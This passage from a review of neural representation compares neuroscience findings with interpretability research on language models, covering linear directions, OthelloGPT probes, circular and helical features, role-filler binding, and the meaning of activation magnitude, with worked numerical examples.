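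Experiments that did measure recognition suggest the opposite. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle found in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* that disabling category-selective units caused separate, selective deficits in recognition. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) reports a similar result for Topo-Omni, a network in which units with the same preference cluster on a simulated sheet. Suppressing its most face-selective units impaired face recognition, and activating such units biased the network towards perceiving faces whatever the input.

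These findings are easier to reconcile if we consider whether anything was refitted after the units were removed. Dipani and Ratan Murty fitted a new predictive model to the remaining units, so it could use the same information from elsewhere in the layer. When researchers instead suppress units inside a working network, the later layers keep the weights they learned with those units present. Rigotti and colleagues' decoder, like the new predictive model, could use information from wherever it remained. Their result therefore shows that the prefrontal population contains task information beyond its cells' individual preferences, but not that the monkey's brain reads it from there.

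## Are directions in activation space the right units for language models?

Language model researchers have mostly moved from single neurons to directions, largely because of how transformers are built. If a feature is stored along one direction, a neuron in a later layer can read it in one step, and other neurons in that layer can read different mixes of features from the same vector. If the feature is instead stored as the product of two coordinates, later layers need extra neurons to compute it before they can use it.

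Linear features are also convenient for researchers. The residual stream is the sum of what earlier components wrote to it, so its projection onto any direction is the sum of those components' contributions. Suppose two attention heads write (1, 0) and (0, 2) and a perceptron writes (2, 2). The stream is then (3, 4), and its projection onto (0.8, 0.6) is 4.8, with 0.8 and 1.2 coming from the heads and 2.8 from the perceptron.

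This argument shows that linear storage takes little computation to read, but not that training always produces it. Perceptrons compute non-linear functions, so they can read other formats with some extra computation. Lee and colleagues describe the idea that networks tend toward easily retrieved formats as largely speculative. They also cite Merullo and colleagues, who found that a linear map from subject to object captures relations that occur often in the training text, such as country and capital, but fails for rarer ones, such as company and chief executive. Earlier work had found the same contrast between those two relations even though the models had learned both well, so a model can learn a relation without storing it in this linear form.

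### Three claims about a concept

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) separate three claims that researchers often treat as one. The subspace claim is that the differences within word pairs such as "king" and "queen", or "man" and "woman", all lie along one line. The measurement claim is that a linear probe can detect the concept. The intervention claim is that adding a vector changes the concept without changing other concepts.

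The claims are easiest to connect at the end of the network. There, the model has a vector λ for the text so far and a vector γ for each possible next word, and the probability of a word is proportional to exp(λ · γ). It follows that

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

The right-hand side is a linear probe. If all the male-female pairs differ in the same direction, one probe direction works for all of them, so the subspace claim implies the measurement claim.

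The intervention claim needs a different vector, as a made-up vocabulary of four words shows:

| | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| Male | king (0, 0) | roi (1, 1) |
| Female | queen (1, 0) | reine (2, 1) |

The gender difference is (1, 0) in both languages, and the language difference is (1, 1) for both genders. Adding (1, 0) to λ raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by 1, but also those of "roi" over "king" by 1, because (1, 0) · (1, 1) = 1. Adding (1, −1) changes the gender but not the language. The best probe for gender, (1, 0), and the best steering vector, (1, −1), are 45 degrees apart.

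Park and colleagues connect the two with what they call a causal inner product. An inner product is a rule for multiplying two vectors to get a number, and it determines which vectors count as being at right angles. Theirs puts concepts at right angles if they can vary independently, as gender and language can. They estimate it from the covariance matrix of the word vectors across the vocabulary:

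⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

For the four words above, Cov(γ)⁻¹ has rows (4, −4) and (−4, 8). The inner product it defines between (1, 0) and (1, 1) is 0, as it should be. The matrix also converts probes into steering vectors. For example, multiplying the probe vector (1, 0) by it gives (4, −4), which points in the steering direction.

The ordinary dot product can't do this reliably because training doesn't fix the angles between word vectors. Stretching all the γ vectors along one axis and shrinking the λ vectors to match would leave every probability unchanged. The causal inner product isn't unique either, because its conditions leave one free number per dimension. Park and colleagues set these numbers to 1 without a principled reason.

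"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tested whether 27 concepts correspond to directions in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The differences between paired words lined up along a shared direction for every concept except the relation between a thing and its part. The model's most likely next word after "Long live the" was "king". Adding a small multiple of the gender vector to the model's activations made "Queen" the most likely, and larger multiples pushed "king" out of the top five.

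The directions for concepts that could vary independently were mostly close to right angles to each other, but this is weaker evidence than it appears. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that the same orthogonality appears practically everywhere, even where it should not. Random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are already nearly orthogonal, and Lee and colleagues cite work showing that rescaling by the covariance can make unrelated vectors nearly orthogonal too. The steering results are better evidence because we would not expect random vectors to change "king" to "queen".

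The proof relies on there being only a dot product between λ and the word probabilities, so it covers only the last layer. At an earlier layer, the remaining heads and perceptrons transform the vector first, so the log-odds need not be a linear function of it. Park and colleagues say they do not address intermediate layers. Yet Lee and colleagues find that most of the clearest results from linear probes and steering come from intermediate layers, while several of the known non-linear representations come from the last layer. Nobody has explained this mismatch. Researchers who cite the theorem to justify steering a middle layer go beyond what it proves.

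### Black and white, or mine and yours?

In the board game Othello, players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move flips any line of the opponent's discs trapped between the new disc and another of the player's own. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer called OthelloGPT on lists of moves. It learned to predict legal moves without being given the rules or a board.

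Li and colleagues then trained probes to tell from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly, but non-linear probes, which were themselves small networks, were wrong on only 1.7 per cent of squares, according to *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025). OthelloGPT therefore seemed to represent the board non-linearly.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained their probes with different labels, which marked each disc as the current player's ("mine") or the opponent's ("yours").

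| Probe | Accuracy at the earliest layer | Best accuracy at any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white, empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Non-linear: black, white, empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear: mine, yours, empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

Always guessing a square's most common state at that point in the game is right 61.8 per cent of the time, so the linear probes for black and white learned little. The probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99 per cent accuracy halfway through the eight-layer network.

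Simple arithmetic shows how the same activations can give both results. Let m be 1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let p be 1 if the current player is black and −1 if white. A disc is black when m × p = 1. Suppose the network stores m and p along separate directions. Whatever weights a linear probe uses, its outputs for the two black cases, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), add up to the same total as its outputs for the two white cases, (1, −1) and (−1, 1). It therefore can't score both black cases above both white ones, just as a receiving neuron couldn't pick out A1 and B2 in the prefrontal example. A non-linear probe can compute m × p itself, so its success shows that the activations determine the colour, but not that the network represents colour.

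Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the network used these directions. They added a "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the residual stream to change one square, then compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. When they flipped a disc, the network averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 when they left the activations alone. With Li and colleagues' more complicated editing method, which used the non-linear probe, it averaged 0.12.

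The board representation may not explain everything the network does. Late in the game, OthelloGPT often computed the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the probes could recover the whole board. Interventions still worked on late positions, so Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has more than one way of finding legal moves.

The Othello case shows that testing how a network encodes a variable also tests the researcher's choice of variable. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network with a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. That neuron represents distance non-linearly but squared distance linearly, and squared distance is the quantity in Newton's law of gravitation. Neuroscientists had a similar problem in the motor cortex, where cells that seemed to encode the direction of the hand might have been encoding muscle speed.

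But if researchers can change the variable whenever a linear probe fails, they can make almost any representation look linear. The Othello relabelling is convincing because there were reasons for it besides improving the probe's fit. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that whether a move is legal depends only on which discs belong to the player and which to the opponent. Some attention heads in OthelloGPT also attended only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's. The new variable also predicted the effects of interventions, which a label chosen only to fit the probe might not do.

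### Circles and spirals

The next challenge to the hypothesis came from concepts that need more than one dimension. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two-dimensional features from pairs of one-dimensional ones. It calls a feature reducible if rotating the axes can split it into two parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might split into independent parts, and breeds of dog into parts that never occur together. Seven points around a circle don't split in either way, because knowing one coordinate narrows down the other whichever axes we choose.

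Engels and colleagues looked for multi-dimensional features by clustering the dictionary directions of sparse autoencoders. In GPT-2, a small, early language model, they found days of the week, months of the year and years of the twentieth century arranged in order around circles. Among 1,000 clusters, these ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combined measure of irreducibility. They found few other interpretable multi-dimensional features, and they don't know whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

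To find out whether models use the circles, the researchers gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B 49 problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral solved 31 and Llama solved 29. The researchers then replaced the activation at the word for the day with its average over all the problems, except in the plane of the circle, where they put the point for a different day. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation with one from a problem about that other day. The plane therefore carried nearly all the information the models used about the starting day.

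GPT-2 also has a weekday circle, but it solved only 8 of the 49 problems, about as many as it would by guessing. Even a model that can do the task may not use the circle to calculate the answer. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites work by Feucht and colleagues in which a Llama model solved problems about cyclic concepts with ordinary base-10 addition.

The evidence that models calculate with circles is stronger for numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that three mid-sized models represent a number as a point on a generalised helix, a spiral built from circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 and a coordinate for the number's size. They argue that the models add two numbers by combining their angles on these circles, a method they call the Clock algorithm. On the circle with period 10, each unit is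 36 degrees, so 7 is at 252 degrees and 5 is at 180. These add up to 432 degrees, the same position as 72 degrees, which represents 2, the last digit of 12. The other circles help determine the rest of the answer.

A model could instead add the size coordinates directly. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that circles are more accurate, much as written digits are more accurate than a slide rule. Their preliminary results indicate that GPT-J would make considerably more errors with the linear method. Removing the helix from the residual stream damaged addition about as much as removing the whole layer's activation. On some other tasks, including integer division and multiplication by 1.5, the helix explained less than a general-purpose fit, so it is probably not the only structure that models use for numbers. *A Geometric Calculator*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, also describes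 an addition module that computes with sets of circles. The numbers 16, 17 and 18 are close together on a circle with period 100, but a feature for odd and even numbers helps separate 17 from its neighbours.

### Can several directions describe a curve?

Defenders of the linear view can reply that a circle lies in a plane and that two directions span a plane. Engels and colleagues accept this, and say their circles are linear in the sense that they occupy a small linear subspace. But they reject the claim that every feature is one-dimensional.

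We can test the reply against Park and colleagues' three claims. If Monday is at (1, 0) and each later day is 51.4 degrees further round the circle, Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Thursday is at (−0.90, 0.43). All seven days lie in one two-dimensional subspace. A linear probe can identify each day, because a straight line can separate any corner of a heptagon from the other six. The reply therefore holds for the claims about subspaces and linear probes.

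It fails for intervention if we want to change each day to the next. The vector from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding it to Thursday gives (−1.28, 1.21), which is well outside the circle at an angle of about 137 degrees. Thursday is at 154 degrees and Friday is at 206, so the vector has moved Thursday slightly back towards Wednesday. Moving every day forward requires a rotation, which adding a single vector can't produce. The two directions are enough to describe where the days are, but to describe how to change the day, we have to treat the plane as one unit.

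Researchers usually draw the curve through a handful of points, so we should also ask whether positions between those points mean anything. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lay a little towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" a little towards Tuesday, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta and colleagues tested this in three models and report detailed results for Llama 3.1 8B. Explicit clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it by similar amounts. When they pushed the activation up to halfway towards the next day, the model's predicted departure time for a train changed by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

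They also moved the activation steadily round the circle at an early layer. The model's output hardly changed near each day but changed quickly between days, as if there were seven separate states. When a prompt expressed uncertainty between two days, the activation moved towards the centre instead of round the circle, so its size may carry information too. Gupta and colleagues caution that low sensitivity to small changes has not been proven to indicate a real state. Weekdays are also especially likely to show separate states, because there are only seven.

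Their result weakens the case for calling the weekday feature a curve. Seven spokes in a plane look more like Elhage and colleagues' pentagon, in which a network packed five one-dimensional features into two dimensions. The days, unlike those features, are in calendar order, but Gupta and colleagues cite evidence that correlations in the training text can produce such an order. The weekday circle is therefore a less certain counterexample to the strong form of the hypothesis than it first seemed. The number helix is a better one, because models appear to use its angles to add.

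### Products of roles and fillers

Another limitation of summing feature vectors is that addition ignores order. If the vector for a sentence is the sum of the vectors for its words, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" have the same representation. This is the same binding problem that led neuroscientists to propose synchrony. In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) surveyed ways networks might represent such structure and called for experiments to find out which ones they use.

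McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, propose that networks multiply a vector for each word (the filler) by a vector for its position in the structure (the role). The tensor product of two vectors is a table containing every entry of one times every entry of the other. For example, let cats be (2, 1) and dogs (1, 3), and let the subject role be (1, 1) and the object role (1, −1):

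| Part | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Cats as subject | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Dogs as object | 1, −1 | 3, −3 |
| Sum: "cats chase dogs" | 3, 1 | 4, −2 |
| Sum: "dogs chase cats" | 3, −1 | 4, 2 |

The table leaves out the verb because it is the same in both sentences. Adding the two animal vectors gives (3, 4) for both sentences, but the sums of products differ. We can find the subject of the first sentence by multiplying each row by the subject role and halving the result. The first row gives (3 + 1)/2 = 2 and the second gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1, so the result is (2, 1), the vector for cats.

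McCoy and colleagues tested the idea by training a separate model, built explicitly from such products, to imitate a network's internal representations. When they replaced the network's representations with these imitations, its behaviour changed little, both in small networks that manipulated lists and in large language models working on arithmetic, logic, code and language. They also edited the products so that "clever" described the object instead of the subject in "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", and the language model behaved as if its input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

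Simple directions could also represent these pairs if each one, such as "cats as subject", had its own direction. With 50,000 words and 20 roles, that would take a million directions, whereas the product scheme needs only 50,020 vectors and a rule for combining them. McCoy and colleagues also trained their imitation on sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, and the imitation still worked on sentences where "scientist" was the subject. If each pair had its own direction, there would be no reason to expect this. The experiment doesn't rule out every alternative, since products are not the only known way to bind words to positions.

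These products fit some versions of the linear hypothesis better than others. The sentence's representation is still a sum of vectors, and a linear operation can recover each word. But no single vector would add cats to the sentence, because the right one depends on whether the cats are chasing or being chased. For sentence structure, the useful unit is the pair of vectors and the rule that multiplies them.

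### What would count against the hypothesis?

In their survey, Lee and colleagues ask whether the linear representation hypothesis is a scientific hypothesis. Two papers used the phrase in 2022 and 447 did in 2025, but many of them justified a linear method by assuming the hypothesis without testing it. The weak form is nearly impossible to refute, and even the strong form can be hard to refute if "feature" is defined vaguely. Smith (2024), in *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, argues that a mechanism that is hard to express in linear directions would be evidence against the hypothesis, but notes that supporters often avoid the problem by loosening the definition of a feature.

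The survey's remedy is to limit each claim to one model, one layer, one feature and one dataset. The feature is linearly represented in that layer if some weights W and offset b predict it from the layer's activations with an average error on that dataset below a stated tolerance. A claim that the network uses the feature needs separate evidence from an intervention that changes the output in the way expected from the feature's meaning. Yao and colleagues would also specify which changes to the activations count only as changes in how they are described.

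The Othello example shows why all four have to be specified. The hypothesis is true of "mine, yours or empty" but false of "black, white or empty" at the middle layer of OthelloGPT, on the same games and with the same tolerance of 2 per cent. The dataset can matter just as much. The survey describes word vectors that solved 75 per cent of the analogies in one test, such as "man is to king as woman is to what?", but under 30 per cent in a larger one. New models also keep replacing those already tested, and a result from Llama 2 is weak evidence about a model with different training data or architecture.

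By this standard, the evidence supports directions for the ownership of Othello discs and, at the last layer of Llama 2, for many contrasts between pairs of words. It supports larger units for numbers in addition and for words in sentences. The survey's definition alone doesn't distinguish directions from larger units, because its linear map can have several outputs. A researcher can predict both coordinates of a weekday from the activation and report that the feature is linear, so a claim that a feature is linear should also state how many dimensions the feature can have.

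The weak form of the hypothesis, like a rate code with no stated time window, can be adjusted until it rules nothing out. Someone who claims that a neuron uses a rate code can keep shortening the window until each one holds at most one spike, and any spike train can then be described as a sequence of counts. Similarly, someone who claims that a feature is linear can keep adding directions until there are as many as the layer has dimensions, which is enough to describe any shape.

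Researchers can vary the number of directions, as they did the window, and record where information or control over the output is lost. They can't vary the choice of feature this way, because "black" and "mine" are not points on a scale. That choice needs a reason from outside the probe's results, such as the rules of the game.

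## Does the size of an activation carry information of its own?

Describing a network by directions alone leaves out how large its activations are. The overall size of a neural response is also a problem for neuroscientists, because many things affect it. Neurons in the visual cortex usually fire more when an image has higher contrast or when the animal is attending to it, and many fire less when the animal has seen the image before. Neuroscientists can't tell which of these is responsible from the number of spikes alone.

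### Response size as certainty

One theory gives response size a definite meaning. As Echeveste and Lengyel (2018) explain in *The Redemption of Noise*, Ma and colleagues proposed in 2006 that a population of neurons represents a whole probability distribution over possible stimuli, not just a best guess. In the simplest version of these probabilistic population codes, the neurons have bell-shaped tuning curves of width w, evenly spaced preferred orientations s₁, s₂ and so on, and independent Poisson noise. If neuron i fires rᵢ spikes and all orientations were equally likely beforehand, the distribution over orientations is also bell-shaped, with

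centre = Σ rᵢsᵢ / Σ rᵢ  and  standard deviation = w / √(Σ rᵢ)

The centre depends on which neurons fire, and the width depends on how many spikes they fire in total. If w is 20 degrees, 16 spikes give a standard deviation of 5 degrees and 64 spikes give 2.5. Higher contrast multiplies every neuron's rate by a common factor, called the gain, so it narrows the distribution without moving its centre.

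A later stage could then combine evidence by adding spikes. Suppose vision gives 48 spikes centred on 10 degrees and touch gives 16 centred on 14. Together they give 64 spikes centred on 11 degrees, which is the best estimate because vision, with a third of the variance, is three times as reliable as touch.

Bays (2016), in *A signature of neural coding at human perceptual limits*, found some support for the theory in people's judgements of orientation. Variations in a population's total spiking could explain the relation between people's confidence and their precision. This evidence is indirect because it comes from fitting a model to behaviour.

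Rival theories link certainty to how much responses vary rather than to their size. *Representation of visual uncertainty through neural gain variability* proposes that greater variability represents greater uncertainty. Variability in the visual cortex is greatest without a stimulus and falls as contrast, stimulus size and attention increase, all of which add to the available information. In *Sampling-based Bayesian inference in recurrent circuits of stochastic spiking neurons*, the population's activity at each moment is a sample from the distribution of possible stimuli. Samples of 9, 10 and 11 degrees would indicate high certainty, and samples of 0, 10 and 20 degrees would indicate low certainty, regardless of the number of spikes.

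Higher contrast makes responses both larger and less variable, so an experiment that changes only contrast can't easily separate these theories. Neuroscientists had the same problem distinguishing hand direction from muscle speed until they changed the arm's posture.

### Response size and memory

A certainty code based on size is also hard to read if size varies with other things. In the inferotemporal cortex, size varies with how memorable an image is. People largely agree about which images are easy to remember, and Jaegle, Mehrpour and colleagues compared predicted human memorability scores with recordings from two monkeys (*Population response magnitude variation in inferotemporal cortex predicts image memorability*, 2019). They treated the spike counts of 707 units as a vector and computed its length. Many analyses of this area rescale all such vectors to the same length, assuming that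 only direction matters for identifying an image.

Length correlated with memorability at 0.68, and at 0.62 after the researchers excluded images of faces and bodies. The average firing rate gave a similar result, so it isn't clear that length is the best measure of size here. To get enough units, the researchers combined sessions by matching different images with similar memorability scores. This averages out other differences between images, so the correlation for individual images is probably weaker.

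Jaegle and colleagues found the same relationship in three artificial networks trained to classify images but not to remember them. The relationship was generally stronger in later layers, and in the network they examined most closely, it was stronger after training than with random weights. Larger responses to memorable images may therefore be a by-product of learning to recognise objects.

Neurons in the inferotemporal cortex fire less when an image is repeated, and many neuroscientists think the brain uses this reduction to recognise the image. But memorable images evoke more spikes than other images, even when repeated. If fewer spikes signalled familiarity, monkeys should be worse at recognising memorable images, yet they are better at it.

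Contrast causes a similar confusion. In *Pinpointing the neural signatures of single-exposure visual recognition memory* (Mehrpour, Meyer and colleagues, 2021), monkeys reported whether images shown at high or low contrast were new or repeated. Suppose, as a made-up example, that repetition lowers two neurons' spike counts by 3 and 1, and low contrast lowers them by 1 and 3. Both lower the total by 4, so the total alone can't distinguish a repeated image from a low-contrast one.

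| Image | Spike counts | Total | 3 × first − second |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, high contrast | 20, 20 | 40 | 40 |
| New, low contrast | 19, 17 | 36 | 40 |
| Repeated, high contrast | 17, 19 | 36 | 32 |
| Repeated, low contrast | 16, 16 | 32 | 32 |

The total is the same for a new image at low contrast and a repeated one at high contrast. The weighted readout in the last column does not change with contrast and separates new from repeated images perfectly.

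The monkeys' answers depended little on contrast. A decoder based on the total count from 856 units confused contrast with repetition and matched the monkeys' pattern of answers poorly, scoring 0.40 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Weighting each unit by its sensitivity to repetition raised the score only to 0.54. When Mehrpour and colleagues corrected the total count for contrast, as in the table, the score rose to 0.88.

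They describe the corrected signal as a reduction in response size, but geometrically it is a projection onto a direction 21 degrees away from the one that weights all units equally. Meyer and Rust (2018), in *Single-exposure visual memory judgments are reflected in inferotemporal cortex*, had similarly found that a weighted readout was better than the total spike count at predicting how quickly monkeys forget images. Familiarity makes responses smaller, but the readout that best matches behaviour doesn't use size alone.

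Bohn, Hacker and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving a paradox about how vision is transformed into familiarity*, looked for the corrected signal in the hippocampus, which receives information from the inferotemporal cortex through other areas. Firing rates for repeated images correlated with memorability at 0.56 in the inferotemporal cortex, but at almost exactly zero in the hippocampus. Repetition still reduced hippocampal firing by 4.6 per cent, and more so for more memorable images. Overall response size is therefore a much clearer sign of familiarity in the hippocampus than in the inferotemporal cortex.

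A weighted readout of the inferotemporal cortex that mostly ignored memorability could explain the monkeys' behaviour. Discarding weak responses could not, because the threshold needed to remove the effect of memorability was so high that almost no information about repetition remained. But Bohn and colleagues only recorded activity, so although their results are consistent with the brain correcting the signal between the inferotemporal cortex and the hippocampus, they don't show how it does so, or that behaviour depends on the signal in the hippocampus.

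### Ramps and steps

It can also be unclear whether a response takes intermediate sizes. When a monkey judges which way a cloud of dots is moving, the average firing rate of many neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) of the parietal cortex ramps up or down over several hundred milliseconds. Neuroscientists usually interpret the firing rate at each moment as the amount of evidence the monkey has accumulated so far.

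But averaging across trials can produce a ramp even when no single trial contains one. Suppose a neuron's firing rate jumps from 10 to 30 spikes a second on each of four trials, at 200, 300, 400 and 500 milliseconds respectively. The average rises through 15, 20 and 25 spikes a second, although the neuron never fired at any of those rates.

Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015), in *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, fitted a ramping model and a stepping model to single-trial spikes from 40 LIP neurons. In the ramping model, the rate drifted randomly towards an upper limit at a speed that depended on the strength of the motion. In the stepping model, the rate jumped up or down once at a random time. The stepping model fitted 31 of the neurons better. It also better matched the variation in responses between trials, and the direction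 of the inferred step predicted the monkey's choice better than the spike count did.

Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016), in their *Comment* on the study, argued that the comparison was unfair. The monkeys probably used only about 70 to 300 milliseconds of motion in trials lasting 500 to 1,000 milliseconds, and could have started accumulating evidence at different times. The stepping model allowed a jump at any time, but the ramping model had a fixed start, so a short ramp at an unpredictable time would look more like a step. Shadlen and colleagues also cited an experiment in which monkeys saw a sequence of shapes, each giving some evidence for one choice. LIP neurons changed their firing by graded amounts after each shape, and later shapes had as much effect as earlier ones. If each neuron stepped only once, later shapes should have had less effect because more neurons would already have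 stepped.

Latimer and colleagues replied in their *Response to Comment* that these points concerned extrapolations they had not made. Their original claim was narrower than the one Shadlen and colleagues attacked, but the objection about start times applies to the model comparison itself. The method can also give unclear results. *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity modulates the moment-to-moment probability of reward-related self-timed movements* used a similar classification on dopamine signals and found that about half the trials looked like ramps and half like steps.

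Recording many neurons at once let researchers study a single decision without averaging over trials. In *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024) recorded up to 203 LIP neurons simultaneously and reduced their activity to a weighted sum. On individual trials, this sum fluctuated as it drifted towards a choice. Its variance grew over time, and the correlations between its values at different moments were close to those of a random walk.

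This is good evidence that the population carries a graded signal, but single neurons might still step. Latimer and colleagues had already pointed out that a population could ramp if its neurons stepped at different times, and *Cortical circuit-based lossless neural integrator for perceptual decision-making* discusses this possibility in a model circuit. But if the neurons stepped independently, their summed activity would be much the same on every trial with the same stimulus. The wandering that Steinemann and colleagues observed therefore requires fluctuations that many neurons share. The shapes experiment is better evidence against a single step in each neuron.

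### Length and coefficient in artificial networks

In an artificial network, the length of an activation vector depends on every feature present, much as a total spike count depends on both contrast and familiarity. A single feature's coefficient reflects only that feature if the others are at right angles to it.

Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, describe the common view that an activation's direction carries meaning, while its size loosely encodes "intensity", "uncertainty" or "strength of representation". According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, the intensity reading suits graded properties such as loudness, but the coefficient for something like the Golden Gate Bridge is better understood as how strongly the input suggests the bridge or makes it relevant.

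These readings are plausible but not interchangeable. A coefficient of 0.5 for "loud" could mean that a sound is definitely of moderate volume or that it may be very loud. Researchers could test which it means by varying loudness and certainty separately in the text, just as Mehrpour and colleagues varied repetition and contrast. They could also replace a feature's coefficient with a fixed value whenever the feature is present. If the network's output stayed the same, only the feature's presence would matter for that output.

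Black and colleagues give another reason for caution. In a network that only multiplies activations by fixed weights and adds them, with no constant offsets, doubling a layer's activations doubles all later activations without changing their directions. Non-linear functions can change the directions. For example, if two neurons in the next layer compute ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(x), inputs of 1, 2 and 4 give (0, 1), (1, 2) and (3, 4), which all point in different directions, and the first neuron is off when the input is 1. In an image classifier, scaling up the hidden activations for a picture of a cougar made the network classify it as a cheetah.

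Black and colleagues propose describing an input partly by which later neurons it switches on and off. In a network of ReLU neurons, all inputs with the same on/off pattern pass through the same linear function (plus a constant). The sizes of the activations are still the inputs to that function, but the pattern shows where changing them can switch the network to a different function.

### Storing a sequence by scale

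Size can also carry information unrelated to intensity or confidence. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes networks trained to read up to nine random tokens, chosen from 30 possibilities, and then repeat them in order. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and stores what it has read in a single state vector. Gates in these networks controlled how much each new token changed the state.

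In the smallest networks, the gates gradually closed as the sequence went on, so each token entered the state at a smaller scale than the one before. A simplified example has two tokens, a and b, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and scales of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 for the three positions. The sequence b, a, b is stored as

1 × (0, 1) + 0.1 × (1, 0) + 0.01 × (0, 1) = (0.1, 1.01)

The largest component is b's, so the network outputs b. Subtracting b at scale 1 leaves (0.1, 0.01), where the largest component is a's, so the network outputs a. Subtracting a at scale 0.1 leaves (0, 0.01), so the last output is b. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network has to peel off the layers in order. The direction identifies the token and the scale gives its position, so 30 directions are enough, compared with 270 if every token had a separate direction for each position.

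A linear probe can't read the second token directly, which is easiest to see with sequences of two tokens:

| Sequence | State vector | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| b, b | (0, 1.1) | b |
| b, a | (0.1, 1) | a |
| a, b | (1, 0.1) | b |
| a, a | (1.1, 0) | a |

All four vectors lie on one straight line, and the second token alternates between a and b along it, so no single threshold can separate the vectors by their second token. A linear probe can read the first token, because the two vectors that start with b come before the two that start with a.

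To test whether the trained networks used such a code, Csordás and colleagues changed one stored token and checked whether the network repeated the edited sequence. In the example, changing the middle a to b means adding 0.1 × [(0, 1) − (1, 0)], which gives (0, 1.11), the code for b, b, b. They learned the token vectors and the scales from data, and compared this method with two that replaced a linear subspace of the state. The table gives each method's success rate:

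| Size of state vector | A subspace for each position | A subspace for each pair of neighbouring tokens | A scale for each position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The two smallest networks repeated at least 95 per cent of sequences correctly, and only the scale-based edits worked on them. The larger networks learned linear solutions. However, as the last column shows, scale-based edits also worked on networks that stored positions in separate subspaces. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the edits were flexible enough to imitate how those networks' gates closed. So a successful edit alone doesn't show which format a network uses, and the case for storage by scale in the small networks also depends on the failure of the linear methods.

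How the networks read their state affected how they stored the sequence in it. During the repeat phase, each network received its previous output as its next input, which it could use to subtract the token it had just produced. In networks of size 64 trained without this feedback, a linear probe recovered 89 per cent of the sequences, compared with 1 per cent in those with feedback. A non-linear probe recovered only 4 per cent in the networks with feedback, but a probe that subtracted one token at a time recovered 97 per cent. Researchers using only the standard probes would have concluded that most of the information was missing.

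The small networks are a counterexample to the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, but they are not evidence that language models work the same way. Csordás and colleagues did not test transformers, and an onion representation suits a task in which the network reads out items in a fixed order, but not one in which it may need any item at any time. The example also concerns the coefficients of individual tokens, not the length of the whole vector. The length of (0.1, 1.01) is about 1.01, from which we can infer almost nothing about the sequence.

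### Scaling and rotating activations

Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, tested the length of the whole vector. They worked mainly with Pythia-410M, a small language model with 24 layers. To compare length with direction fairly, they moved each activation vector h the same distance δ in two ways. One changed only its length:

h′ = αh,  with α = 1 ± δ/‖h‖

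The other changed only its direction:

h′ = ‖h‖ (cos θ · ĥ + sin θ · v̂),  with θ = arccos(1 − δ²/2‖h‖²)

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h, ĥ is h scaled to length one, and v̂ is a random unit vector perpendicular to h. If h has length 20 and δ is 5, the first method multiplies h by 0.75 or 1.25, and the second rotates it by about 14.4 degrees.

The researchers made these changes at every token in layers 8 to 15. They measured the effect on prediction error (the loss) for 281 sentences from Wikipedia, and on a grammar test with 200 pairs of sentences such as "The dogs run" and "The dogs runs". At a displacement of 1, rotation raised the loss 42.9 times as much as scaling did. At larger displacements, the two tests gave opposite rankings:

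| Displacement | Rise in loss: scaling | Rise in loss: rotation | Drop in grammar accuracy: scaling | Drop in grammar accuracy: rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.70 | 3.76 | 20.4 points | 1.6 points |
| 10 | 3.26 | 7.06 | 33.5 points | 12.4 points |
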